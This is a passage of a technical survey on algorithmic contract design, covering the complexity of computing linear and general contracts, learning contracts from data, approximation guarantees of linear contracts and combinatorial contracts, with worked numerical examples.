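To see how an action drops out, suppose the agent had a fourth action with an expected reward of 5 and a cost of 1.6. He would prefer it to action 2 only at shares above 0.6, but he would prefer action 3 to it at any share above 0.4, so its line is never on top. A coin flip between actions 2 and 3 also has an expected reward of 5 but an average cost of only 1.5, so under any linear contract at least one of those two actions gives the agent a higher net payoff than the fourth. A nonlinear contract might still induce the fourth action if that action's outcomes had a distinctive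 pattern.

The lines also show why the best linear contract pays nothing in the earlier example with six outcomes. The lines of actions 1, 2 and 3 all meet at a share of about 0.67, so action 2 is never better than both of the others. Inducing action 4 instead of action 3 would require a share of $0.2/0.1 = 2$, which is twice the whole reward. The principal therefore only has to compare shares of zero and about 0.67, and a share of zero earns more.

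Once the principal has the expected rewards, sorting takes about $n \log n$ steps, and the later steps take time proportional to $n$. The number of additions, multiplications and comparisons does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the table have, so computer scientists call the method strongly polynomial. The linear programs for the best contract of any shape can also be solved in polynomial time, but known methods need more steps when the numbers have more digits. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists as an open question whether any strongly polynomial algorithm finds the best general contract.

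### When there are too many outcomes to list

The difference grows when each outcome is a combination of events. In *The Complexity of Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020) study a company that hires an agent to sell $m$ products. If he takes action $i$, he sells product $j$ with probability $q_{ij}$, independently of the others, and the sale earns the company $r_j$. An outcome is the set of products he sells, so 30 products already give too many outcomes to list.

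The company needs only the average reward to find its best linear contract, and the average is a short sum:

$$R_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} q_{ij}\, r_j .$$

With 30 products, this takes 30 multiplications for each action. The formula holds even if the sales are not independent, since the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The sorting method then works as before.

The best general contract is much harder to find. Dütting and colleagues proved that computing it is NP-hard even if the number of actions is fixed. But if the number of actions is fixed and the agent will take any action that nets him within $\delta$ of his best one, an algorithm can find a contract that earns the company at least as much as the best exact contract, in time polynomial in $m$ and $1/\delta$.

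If the number of actions can grow too, it is NP-hard to guarantee the company any constant fraction of its best payoff. The proof starts from another NP-hard problem, telling satisfiable logical formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. Dütting and colleagues convert each formula into a contract problem where some contract earns the company all of the welfare if the formula is satisfiable, but every contract earns only a fraction of it if the formula is of the second kind. An algorithm that came close enough to the best payoff would therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula.

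This result also implies that linear contracts cannot guarantee any constant fraction of the best payoff unless P equals NP. The sorting method finds the best linear contract quickly, so such a guarantee would make it a fast algorithm of the kind the proof rules out.

A principal who has no formula for the probabilities may still observe samples of what each action produces. Averages are easy to estimate from samples, but the best general contract may depend on a very rare outcome that is strong evidence of effort, and a reasonable number of samples may miss it. Dütting and colleagues showed that near-optimal general contracts cannot be found in this setting without strong assumptions, such as a minimum probability for every outcome that can occur.

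### When the principal does not know the agent

So far the principal has known the agent's costs and probabilities. But a company that sets one commission rate for its whole sales force faces many kinds of agent, which economists call types. Suppose the principal knows how common each type is but not which type she has hired.

Under a linear contract, each type has its own upper envelope and at most $n-1$ critical values. As the share grows, the average reward over all types never falls and rises only at these critical values, so the best share is again zero or a critical value of some type. With $T$ types there are at most $T(n-1)+1$ candidates.

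Suppose that 60% of salespeople are like the agent in the worked example, and the other 40% have costs that are 50% higher, 1.5 for action 2 and 3 for action 3. The second group's critical values are 3/8 and 3/4. The principal has four positive shares to compare.

| Share | Reward, lower-cost type | Reward, higher-cost type | Average reward | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
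| 3/8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 3/4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |

The principal should offer a share of one half and keep 2.6. If she could tell the types apart, she would offer the higher-cost type 3/8 and keep 2.8 on average, so she loses 0.2 by not knowing the agent's type.

The best general contract is hard to compute in this setting. To find it with linear programs, the principal would have to solve a separate program for each combination of the types' actions. Three actions and two types give nine programs, but three actions and 20 types give about 3.5 billion, while the best share is still among at most 41 candidates. In *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) proved that, for some constant fraction below 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that fraction of the best profit unless P equals NP, even if each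 type has only five actions. The same holds if the principal may offer a menu of contracts from which each agent picks one.

In *Bayesian Agency*, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2021) strengthened the result for a single contract by showing that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to find a contract within a factor of $T^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the best.

The proof starts from a network of points, some joined by lines, and turns each point into a type of agent. Each type has one profitable action, which half the time yields a signal that is worthless to the principal but characteristic of that type. To induce the action cheaply, the principal must pay for the signal. But if two types are neighbours in the network, paying for one type's signal gives the other a reason to choose a nearly worthless action that sometimes produces the same signal. The principal can therefore profit substantially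 only from a set of types that contains no two neighbours. Finding the largest such set, even approximately, is NP-hard.

Despite these results, Guruganesh and colleagues and Castiglioni and colleagues both found polynomial-time algorithms for the best single general contract when either the number of types or the number of outcomes is fixed. According to *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2025), later work also made it feasible to compute nearly optimal contracts if the principal may randomize.

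### Too high is safer than too low

A principal who does not know the exact critical values should set the share slightly too high rather than too low. If she pays a share $\varepsilon$ higher than she intended, the agent's expected reward does not fall, so she loses at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that reward. When rewards are scaled so that the largest possible reward is 1, the loss is at most $\varepsilon$, whatever actions the agent has.

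Setting the share slightly too low can reduce the principal's earnings much more than setting it slightly too high. In the worked example, a share of 0.51 earns her 2.94 instead of 3. A share of 0.49 earns her only 2.04, because the agent switches to action 2. At a share of 0.24, he does nothing and she earns nothing.

This asymmetry makes it possible to learn a good share by trial and error. Chien-Ju Ho, Aleksandrs Slivkins and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan began this line of work with online marketplaces for small tasks in mind, and published it in full in 2016. In each round a new worker arrives, the principal posts a contract, and she sees the result but not the worker's type or action. Her regret is how much lower her total profit is than if she had used the best single contract in every round.

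Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022) analyse a simple method for linear contracts in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*. The principal considers only the shares $0, \varepsilon, 2\varepsilon, \dots, 1$. For each share, she keeps a running average of her profit and adds a margin that shrinks as she tries that share more often. In each round she offers the share with the highest total. The margin helps keep her from abandoning a good share after a few unlucky rounds.

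Her regret over $S$ rounds has two parts. The best share may lie between two grid points, but the next point above it is at most $\varepsilon$ away, so she loses at most $\varepsilon S$ by using the grid. She also loses about $\sqrt{S/\varepsilon}$ while finding the best of about $1/\varepsilon$ shares, ignoring small logarithmic factors. A finer grid reduces the first loss and increases the second. The two are equal when $\varepsilon = S^{-1/3}$, and the regret is then of order $S^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, the grid has steps of 0.01 and each loss is about 10,000, or 1% of the largest reward per round. Over a thousand rounds, the steps are 0.1 and each loss is about 10%.

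No method can improve on the order $S^{2/3}$. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an agent whose actions all earn the principal nearly the same at their critical values, but one is better by about $\varepsilon$. The principal has to test about $1/\varepsilon$ intervals of shares, and detecting the difference takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries in each, or $1/\varepsilon^3$ in total. With $S$ rounds, she cannot reliably detect a difference much smaller than $S^{-1/3}$, and she loses about $S^{2/3}$ by missing a difference of about that size in most rounds.

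### Why general contracts are slow to learn

If the principal may pay any amount between 0 and 1 for each of $m$ outcomes, her regret over $S$ rounds is at least of order $S^{1-1/(m+2)}$. With many outcomes the exponent is close to 1, so her average loss per round hardly shrinks. With ten outcomes, reducing it to 0.1 takes on the order of $10^{12}$ rounds, against $10^3$ for a linear contract, ignoring constants. Zhu and colleagues also found a method whose regret is at most about $\sqrt m \cdot S^{1-1/(2m+1)}$. Ho and colleagues had an earlier upper bound, but only for regret relative to the best contract on a finite grid. They also assumed that better results always bring higher pay and that, of any two actions, one gives a higher chance of reaching each level of result.

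General contracts also have a safe direction, but it is harder to use. Suppose the principal keeps $r_j - t_j$ on outcome $j$ and raises each payment $t_j$ by $\varepsilon(r_j - t_j)$. By the argument that put the actions in order, the agent's new choice gives the principal at least as much profit as before, measured at the old payments. She gives up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that profit, so her profit falls by at most that fraction. For a linear contract, this change raises the share. For a general contract, the safe direction depends on all $m$ payments, and a change in nearly any other direction may make the agent switch to an action that is much worse for the principal. Her grid of trial contracts must then cover every direction in $m$ dimensions, and its size grows exponentially with $m$.

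The lower bound for general contracts holds even if every agent has the same type, but the proof uses an agent whose number of actions is exponential in $m$. The 2026 survey by Dütting and colleagues cites later work showing that good general contracts can be learned faster when the agent has few actions or when the outcome probabilities satisfy extra conditions. The survey lists as an open problem whether the monotone likelihood ratio property is enough.

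All these bounds assume that each worker takes his best action in his own round. A worker who expected to return could slack at a low share, hoping for a better offer later, which would make the principal's averages misleading.

### Learning from a sample of known agents

Some principals have better data, such as a platform that may know a number of past agents well enough to work out how each would respond to any contract. The question is how many agents it must study before the share that does best in the sample is nearly best for the whole population.

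The 2025 paper on pseudo-dimension answers this with a measure from statistics. Take a group of agent types and set a profit target for each. Call the group flexible if, whichever of its members one picks, some share meets the targets of exactly those members and misses all the others. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest flexible group. A high value means that the contracts can fit accidents of the sample, so the principal needs more data. If profits lie between 0 and 1, a sample of order

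$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough to estimate the profit from every share to within $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$, where $d$ is the pseudo-dimension.

Dütting and colleagues proved that for linear contracts $d$ grows only like the logarithm of the number of critical values. This is because, as the share rises from 0 to 1, the profit from a type with $k$ critical values can jump above its target at most $k$ times and fall below it at most $k+1$ times. A group of $N$ types therefore produces at most $N(2k+1)+1$ patterns of hits and misses, but a flexible group must produce all $2^N$. With 1,000 critical values per type, a flexible group can have at most 14 members, and with a million it can have at most 25.

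The principal can remove even this dependence by rounding shares up to a multiple of $\varepsilon$, which costs her at most $\varepsilon$. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, proved that she doesn't need to round. A sample of order $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for all shares at once, however many actions and outcomes there are, and no method can improve on this order. His theorem requires $3456\ln(4/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ agents, which is about 1.5 million for an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, though he did not try to make the constant small. The rounded version is more useful to a firm. By a standard bound on averages, a principal who tests only the 11 shares from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 needs about 300 agents for the same accuracy on each of them.

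General contracts need more data here too, but far less than in the trial-and-error setting. If payments lie between 0 and 1, the sample size needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of outcomes. The exponential data requirement in the trial-and-error setting therefore comes from having to infer each agent's hidden options from results alone. If payments have no upper limit, no finite sample is enough.

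The number of critical values thus affects both the time needed to compute the best share and the amount of data needed to learn it, as Feldman's survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) points out. This matters most when the agent can combine tasks, because he then has too many possible actions to sort. *Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types* (2026) shows that the principal can still find the best share quickly if there are few critical values and the agent's best response to any given share can be computed quickly.

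## How much a linear contract can lose, 2019 to 2023

The best linear contract is easy to find, but it may earn the principal less than a contract of another shape. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues worked out how large the approximation factor of linear contracts can be. This factor is the principal's best payoff from any contract divided by her best payoff from a linear one.

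- If the agent has $n$ actions, the factor is at most $n$, and in some problems it comes as close to $n$ as one likes.
- If the highest expected reward is $H$ times the lowest, the factor is at most a constant times $\log H$.
- If the highest cost is $C$ times the lowest positive cost, the factor is at most a constant times $\log C$.
- If one knows only that there are three outcomes, or any larger number, the factor has no limit.

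### Why the factor cannot exceed the number of actions

The principal can earn at most $W$, the highest welfare any action creates, because the agent's expected pay must cover his cost. The proof therefore compares the principal's profit from the best linear contract with $W$.

Number the actions that the agent takes as his share rises from 0 to 1, starting with a free one. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share at which he switches to action $i$, with $\alpha_1 = 0$. At that share he is indifferent between action $i$ and the one before it, so

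$$\alpha_i R_i - c_i \;=\; \alpha_i R_{i-1} - c_{i-1} \;\le\; R_{i-1} - c_{i-1}.$$

Adding the principal's payoff, $(1-\alpha_i)R_i$, to both ends gives

$$R_i - c_i \;\le\; (R_{i-1} - c_{i-1}) + (1-\alpha_i)R_i .$$

Each step up the list therefore adds no more welfare than the principal earns at that critical value. The welfare of the free action is $R_1$, which is what she earns at a share of zero. At a share of 1 the agent keeps the whole reward and takes the action with the highest welfare, so the list ends at $W$. If it has $N$ actions, adding up the steps gives

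$$W \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-\alpha_i)R_i \;\le\; N \cdot \max_i\,(1-\alpha_i)R_i .$$

Since $N$ is at most $n$, the best linear contract earns at least $W/n$.

In the worked example with rewards 0, 1 and 7, the steps add 0, 3 and 1 to welfare, and the principal's payoffs at the same shares are 0, 3 and 3. A principal can also use $W$ to bound how much she can lose by using a linear contract, and she needs only the cost and average reward of each action to do so. Here $W$ is 4 and her best linear payoff is 3, so no contract can earn her more than 4/3 times as much. The best contract actually earns her about 1.17 times as much.

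### A case where every useful share earns the same

Dütting and colleagues built their worst case so that the principal gains nothing by raising the agent's share. Here is an example with three actions.

| Action | Cost | Certain reward | Welfare | Lowest share that induces it | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 10 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 100 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |

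Each action always yields its own reward, so the principal can tell from the reward which action the agent took. If she pays 97.2 for a reward of 100 and nothing otherwise, the agent takes action 3 and she keeps the full 2.8.

A share of 0.99 also gets the agent to take action 3. He needs a share that large because action 3 brings in 90 more than action 2 but costs him 89.1 more. The share applies to all 100 units, so he nets 1.8 and the principal keeps 1. The linear contract creates as much welfare as the best contract but gives most of it to the agent.

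The factor of 2.8 gets closer to 3 as the rewards get further apart. With rewards of 1, 100 and 10,000 and costs chosen in the same way, it is 2.98. The construction extends to any number of actions, and Dütting and colleagues call it the equal-revenue setting in their 2026 introduction.

A simple non-linear contract would also solve the principal's problem here. She could keep the first 2.8 of any reward and give the agent the rest, as if he owed her a debt. A reward of 100 would leave him 97.2, just enough to cover his cost, and a reward of 10 would leave him 7.2, which is too little to cover it.

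### Contracts whose pay never falls

Dütting and colleagues found that in some problems debt, like every other contract whose pay never falls as the reward rises, earns only about $1/(n-1)$ of the optimum.

Suppose success is worth about 100. A free action succeeds 1% of the time, and an action that costs 8.1 succeeds 10% of the time. A third costs 97.2 and always succeeds, yielding 100.01 1% of the time and 100 otherwise. A fourth costs 100 and always yields 100.02.

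The best contract pays 9,720 for a reward of 100.01 and nothing otherwise. Only the third action can produce that reward, so the agent takes that action for an average payment of 97.2, and the principal keeps 2.8. If pay may not fall as the reward rises, she would also owe at least 9,720 for a reward of 100.02, which the agent can produce with certainty at a cost of 100. She instead has to pay nearly the same amount for all three successful rewards. That amount must be about 99 to keep the agent from taking the cheaper actions, so she keeps about 1.

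No firm would offer the best contract in this comparison, which pays the agent 97 times what he produced for hitting one exact figure, so the example is weak evidence against linear pay in practice. The equal-revenue setting is stronger evidence, because there a plain bonus does better than paying the agent any fixed share of output.

### Why the number of outcomes does not help

With two outcomes, one of them worth nothing, a linear contract is exactly optimal. *The Complexity of Continuous Contract Design over Polymatroids* (2026) proves this even for an agent with infinitely many actions. With a third outcome, a linear contract may no longer be optimal, even if that outcome almost never occurs.

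Suppose a project yields 100 or nothing. The agent can succeed with probability 1% at no cost, 10% at a cost of 8.1, or 100% at a cost of 97.2. The expected rewards and costs are the same as in the equal-revenue example, so the best linear contract earns the principal 1. With only two outcomes, no other contract earns the principal more.

Now suppose that the most expensive action yields 101 instead of 100 once in a thousand times. The principal can pay 97,200 for a reward of 101 and nothing otherwise. The agent then takes the most expensive action for an average payment of 97.2, and she keeps 2.8 on average. The best linear contract still earns her about 1. With more actions, the factor grows in the same way while the number of outcomes stays at three. *Contract Design for Sequential Actions* (2024) shows that three outcomes are also enough for the factor to grow in proportion to the number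 of actions when an agent takes several actions one after another.

### What has to go wrong together

The limit that depends on rewards comes from a calculation that Guruganesh and colleagues also use. Let $R(\alpha)$ be the average reward of the action the agent takes at share $\alpha$. The area under the curve $R(\alpha)$ from 0 to any share is the agent's net payoff at that share, as in the analysis of random shares. At a share of 1 the agent's net payoff is $W$, so the area from 0 to 1 is $W$.

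Let $P$ be the principal's payoff from the best linear contract. Her payoff at any share is $(1-\alpha)R(\alpha)$, so $R(\alpha)$ is at most $P/(1-\alpha)$. It is also at most $R_N$, the reward of the action with the highest welfare. The area is therefore limited:

$$W \;\le\; \int_0^{1-P/R_N} \frac{P}{1-\alpha}\,d\alpha \;+\; P \;=\; P\left(1 + \ln\frac{R_N}{P}\right).$$

The principal earns the lowest reward with a share of zero, so $R_N/P$ is at most $H$ and the factor she loses is at most $1 + \ln H$. If the highest reward is 1,000 times the lowest, she loses a factor of at most 7.9, however many actions the agent has. The same limit holds when the free action earns nothing, if $H$ is instead the ratio of the highest to the lowest positive reward. In the worked example $H$ is $6/4$, so the limit is 1.41.

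Dütting and colleagues reached a limit of the same order by grouping actions whose rewards differ by less than a factor of 2. No limit of a smaller order is possible. If an agent has ten actions that yield rewards of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 with certainty, and the costs follow the equal-revenue pattern, the principal earns 5.5 from the best contract and 1 from the best linear one.

By the same inequality, the principal loses at most a factor of 2.7 if the welfare of the best action is half of its reward, and at most a factor of 4 if the welfare is a fifth of the reward. The loss can be much larger only if cost uses up nearly all of the reward, as in the equal-revenue example, where it uses up 97.2%.

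Dütting and colleagues grouped actions whose costs differ by less than a factor of 2. Either the rewards within a group are also fairly close, or the agent will take one of the group's more valuable actions for a share of one half or less. In both cases, some linear contract earns at least a quarter of what the group adds to welfare.

Each of these limits alone caps the loss, so linear pay does very badly only if the agent has many actions and both their rewards and their costs vary widely. Dütting and colleagues observe that few, if any, popular versions of the model have all three features.

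Guruganesh and colleagues found a much smaller loss when costs rise in equal steps, as they might if each extra hour of work costs the agent the same. Suppose each step costs $\delta$ and the free action earns nothing. The agent takes the steps that add most to the reward first. If step $i$ adds $w_i$, the reward after it is at least $i\,w_i$. He takes that step at a share of $\delta/w_i$, so the principal's payoff is at least

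$$\left(1-\frac{\delta}{w_i}\right) i\,w_i \;=\; i\,(w_i-\delta),$$

which is $i$ times the welfare that the step adds. No step $i$ can therefore add more than $P/i$, and the factor is at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$, with one term for each step. For 100 steps this comes to 5.2, although the general limit would be 101.

These are all worst cases, so a principal cannot use them to estimate how much she would lose on an ordinary job. The earlier example with six outcomes has a factor of about 1.5, and the one with guaranteed rewards of 1 and 3 has a factor of 1.67. Neither represents an ordinary job, because Dütting and colleagues made up the first to show how strange an optimal contract can look and the second to show that linear pay can fall short.

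### When the principal is unsure of the agent's costs

The bad cases depend on the principal knowing the agent's costs exactly, so that she can set a bonus that just covers them. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2022) studies a principal who knows only how costs are distributed among agents. Each action takes a known number of units of effort, and the agent's cost per unit is private. *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2021) introduced this model and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the best contract when the number of actions is fixed.

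Suppose that in the worked example action 2 takes one unit of effort and action 3 takes two, and that the cost per unit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. If the contract gives the agent half the reward, agents with a cost below 1 take action 3, those between 1 and 2 take action 2, and the rest do nothing. The principal earns on average half of $\tfrac14\cdot 6 + \tfrac14 \cdot 4$, or 1.25.

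No contract or menu of contracts can earn the principal more than a linear contract that gives the agent half the reward. To get one more unit of effort from an agent whose cost per unit is $c$, she has to pay him $c$. She also has to pay more to every agent with a lower cost, since they could act as if their cost were $c$. When costs are spread evenly upward from zero, these extra payments add another $c$ for each agent at that cost. She therefore wants each agent to take the action that maximizes its reward minus $2c$ per unit of effort. An agent who gets half the reward maximizes half the reward minus $c$ per unit, which leads to the same choice. The agents with the highest costs do nothing and receive nothing, so she pays no more than these choices require.

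If the principal knew the cost per unit was 1, a bonus for a reward of 7 would earn her 3.5, while the best share would earn her 3. The bonus loses this advantage when she has to set the same bonus for agents with very different costs.

Alon and colleagues proved weaker guarantees for other distributions. If costs start at zero and higher costs are never more common than lower ones, some linear contract earns at least half of the best possible profit. If costs follow a bell-shaped distribution cut off at zero, some linear contract earns at least a third, as long as the standard deviation is at least about 1.8 times the mean of the uncut curve.

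The general argument uses the fact that an agent with cost $c$ and share $\alpha$ makes the same choice as an agent with cost $c/\alpha$ who keeps the whole reward. At a share of one half, for example, an agent with a cost of 1 makes the efficient choice for an agent with a cost of 2. If agents with higher costs account for a good part of the possible welfare, the principal can get a similar output from the low-cost agents and keep a fixed fraction of it. The argument gives no guarantee if all agents have the same cost.

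A linear contract can still lose a lot when costs vary widely. Suppose the cost per unit of effort is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, and the agent can produce 10 with 8.1 units of effort or 100 with 97.2 units. Only agents with a cost below about 1.23, fewer than one in 400, can create any welfare, so the principal's problem is almost the same as if the cost were known to be close to 1. With more actions of this kind, the factor again grows in proportion to $n$, but in this model it never exceeds $n$, whatever the distribution of costs.

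Alon and colleagues found cases in which the number of contracts in the best menu grows with the number of actions, and others in which the best menu earns the principal less when agents' costs fall. A very low-cost agent may be able to collect a large payment that the principal meant for another agent.

### When agents differ in other ways

The principal can lose much more if agents differ in what their work produces. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that if $T$ equally common types have the same costs but different chances of each outcome, the best linear contract earns at least a fraction of order $1/(n\log T)$ of welfare, and that no better guarantee is possible. If the types' costs differ too, they prove a guarantee of order $1/(nT)$. The principal can achieve it by finding the best share for each type separately and offering whichever earns most from the whole population.

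A linear contract can lose a lot when there are many types of agent, even if each agent only chooses whether to work. Castiglioni and colleagues proved this with the example below, shown for three types and scaled up for readability.

| Type | Fraction of agents | Reward if he works | Cost | Lowest share at which he works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/21 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| B | 4/21 | 2 | 1.5 | 3/4 |
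| C | 16/21 | 1 | 0.875 | 7/8 |

The best contract pays 2 for a reward of 4, 1.5 for a reward of 2 and 0.875 for a reward of 1. Everyone works, and the principal keeps 0.286 on average. The best linear contract pays a share of 7/8. Everyone still works, but the principal pays types A and B far more than their costs and keeps 0.167. The example can be extended by adding types, each more common than the last and with a smaller margin. With $T$ types, the best contract earns at least $T/2$ times as much as the best linear one.

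No polynomial-time algorithm for computing contracts can guarantee a factor much below $T$ either, unless P equals NP.

The large factors again come from thin margins. The area calculation still works if $W$ and $R(\alpha)$ are averages over all types, so a principal whose agents could create welfare worth half of their output loses at most a factor of 2.7, however many types there are. Castiglioni and colleagues made a similar point by allowing a small fixed loss as well as a factor. Scale rewards so that the largest is 1, and let $OPT$ be the payoff from the best contract. For any whole number $I$, one of the shares $\tfrac12, \tfrac34, \tfrac78, \dots, 1-2^{-I}$ earns at least

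$$\frac{OPT - 2^{-I}}{2I}.$$

With ten shares, the principal is guaranteed at least a twentieth of the best payoff, minus a fixed loss of less than 0.0001. This guarantee is weak but holds for any number of actions, outcomes and types. Castiglioni and colleagues also showed that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed loss that shrinks faster than exponentially as the allowed approximation factor grows.

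## One agent who can combine many actions, 2021 to 2026

A salesperson can call old customers, prepare a demonstration, write a detailed proposal, or do any combination of these, instead of only choosing one of three levels of effort. *Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2021) models this choice. The agent has $n$ actions and may take any set $S$ of them. His cost is the sum of the costs of the actions he takes, and the project succeeds with probability $f(S)$, which never falls when he adds an action. Success is worth 1 to the principal and failure is worth nothing, so the theorem about two outcomes applies and no contract beats the best share $\alpha$. For projects with more outcomes, the same results hold for the best linear contract if $f(S)$ stands for the average reward.

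At a share of $\alpha$, the agent picks the set that maximizes

$$\alpha f(S) - \sum_{i \in S} c_i ,$$

and the principal keeps $(1-\alpha)f(S)$. Each set is one line on the graph of the upper envelope. As the share rises, the agent still moves through sets in order of increasing reward and cost, and the best share is still zero or a critical value. But the principal can no longer sort all the lines, because there are $2^n$ of them. She needs the agent's best responses to form a short list, and she needs a way to find that list without examining every set.

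### The agent as a shopper

Dividing the agent's payoff by $\alpha$ doesn't change his ranking of the sets, so he also maximizes

$$f(S) - \sum_{i\in S} \frac{c_i}{\alpha} .$$

An agent who receives a share $\alpha$ of the reward faces the same problem as a shopper who values a bundle $S$ at $f(S)$ and pays $c_i/\alpha$ for item $i$. A single demand query at these prices therefore gives the agent's best response.

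A principal can compute any value of $f$ with a modest number of demand queries. But for many kinds of reward function, no fast algorithm can answer a demand query using value queries, under standard assumptions such as $P \neq NP$.

*Combinatorial Contract Design* has an example with three actions whose contributions add up. They raise the chance of success by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and cost the agent 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. At a share of one half, their prices (cost divided by share) are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent takes action 1, which is worth more than its price, and leaves out action 3, which is worth less. Action 2 is worth exactly its price, and he takes it because ties are broken in the principal's favour.

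Each action's contribution does not depend on the other actions, so he takes action $i$ once the share reaches $c_i/f(\{i\})$. The critical values are therefore 1/3, 1/2 and 4/5.

| Share | Agent's actions | Chance of success | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1/2 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4/5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.2 |

The best share is one half. The agent has eight possible sets, but only four of them, including the empty one, are ever his best response.

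### Searching for the critical values

The 2021 algorithm moved from each critical value to the next, which required a special procedure for each kind of reward function. Dütting, Feldman and Gal Tzur (2023), in *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes*, replaced it with a search that works for every reward and cost function. Eisner and Severance had described this search in 1976 for other optimization problems. *On Supermodular Contracts and Dense Subgraphs* (2023) independently reached a similar result.

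The principal starts with the agent's best responses at the two ends of a range of shares. If they are the same set, the range contains no critical value. If they are different sets, $S$ and $T$, she computes the share at which their lines cross,

$$\gamma = \frac{c(T)-c(S)}{f(T)-f(S)},$$

where $c(S)$ is the total cost of $S$. Then she finds the agent's best response at $\gamma$. If it is $T$, then $\gamma$ is the only critical value in the range. If it is some new set, she repeats the procedure on each side of $\gamma$.

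In the example, the agent takes no actions at a share of 0 and all three at a share of 1. The payoff lines for these two sets cross at $0.6/1 = 0.6$, where his best response is a new set, actions 1 and 2. The lines for the empty set and for actions 1 and 2 cross at $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, where he takes only action 1. There are no new sets at the three remaining crossings, 1/3, 1/2 and 4/5, so these shares are the critical values. The search took seven best responses.

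The search cannot miss a critical value, because the agent's highest payoff is a convex function of the share. Suppose no set beats $S$ and $T$ at the point where their lines cross. The payoff curve then meets the line for $S$ at the left end of the range and at the crossing. Between those points, the curve cannot rise above the line because it is convex, and it cannot fall below the line because the agent can always choose $S$. The curve therefore follows the line for $S$ up to the crossing and, by the same argument, the line for $T$ from there to the right end.

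After the two best responses at the ends, each further one either confirms a critical value or reveals a set that the principal has not seen, so she needs at most $2k+1$ best responses when there are $k$ critical values. She can find the best share in polynomial time if the number of critical values is polynomial in $n$ and there is a fast way to compute the agent's best response. Whether these conditions hold depends on how the actions combine.

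### How actions can combine

Economists and computer scientists sort reward functions into classes that they first developed for auctions, where $f$ is a buyer's value for a bundle of goods.

| Class | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | An action always adds the same amount | The three actions above |
| Gross substitutes | A higher price for one action never makes a shopper drop another | Three ways of reaching one customer, of which only the best counts |
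| Submodular | An action never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it | Actions 1 and 2 give 0.3 each and 0.5 together, and any set with action 3 gives 0.6 |
| XOS | $f$ is the highest of several additive functions | The best schedule of meetings, described below |
| Subadditive | Two sets together give no more than the sum of what each gives | Any one or two of three actions give 0.3, and all three give 0.6 |
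| Supermodular | An action never adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it | A computer and a course in using it give 0.1 each and 0.4 together |

The first five classes are nested, each containing the one above it. Supermodular functions describe actions that help each other, and the only supermodular functions in any of the other five classes are additive.

The submodular example in the table comes from *Combinatorial Contracts*, and it violates the rule for gross substitutes. At prices of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the shopper can net 0.3 either from actions 1 and 2 or from action 3 alone. If the price of action 1 rises to 0.11, action 3 becomes the only best choice, so he drops action 2 even though its price has not changed.

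For the XOS example, suppose an agent can prepare to meet client A in the morning, client A in the afternoon, or client B in the morning. A meeting with A adds 0.2 to the chance of success, and a meeting with B adds 0.1. He can hold only one meeting in each slot, and a second meeting with the same client adds nothing. If he has prepared only A's morning meeting, preparing B's adds nothing, because both need the same slot and A's adds more. If he has prepared both of A's meetings, preparing B's adds 0.1, because he can meet A in the afternoon instead. An action can add more to a larger set of actions, so the function is not submodular.

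### Why substitutes give a short list

For gross substitutes, a greedy method answers a demand query. It starts with no actions and repeatedly adds the one whose contribution most exceeds its price, until no remaining action contributes more than its price. The method can fail for other submodular functions. In the submodular example at prices of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.35, it adds action 3 first and ends with a net value of 0.25, but actions 1 and 2 together net 0.3.

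As his share rises, the agent may drop an action and then resume it at a higher share. *Combinatorial Contract Design* shows this with three actions that cost 0.0125, 0.0375 and 0.125. Action 1 alone gives a reward of 0.25, action 2 alone gives 0.5, and the two together give only 0.55. Action 3 always adds 0.25. The agent takes action 1 at a share of 0.05, replaces it with action 2 at 0.1, adds action 1 back at 0.25, and adds action 3 at 0.5. The principal does best by offering a share of 0.1, which leaves her 0.45.

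Dütting and colleagues proved that a gross substitutes function has at most $n(n+1)/2$ critical values. The main step is to show that the agent's set can change in only two ways.

Suppose that exactly two sets, $S$ and $T$, are best at some critical value. If $S$ contained two actions $a$ and $b$ that $T$ lacks, a tiny rise in the price of $a$ would make $T$ the only best set. The shopper would then drop $b$ although its price had not changed, which the rule for gross substitutes forbids. So $S$ has at most one action that $T$ lacks, and by the same argument $T$ has at most one that $S$ lacks. The agent can therefore only add an action, drop one, or exchange one for another. Because his total cost rises at every critical value, he must either add an action or exchange one for a costlier one.

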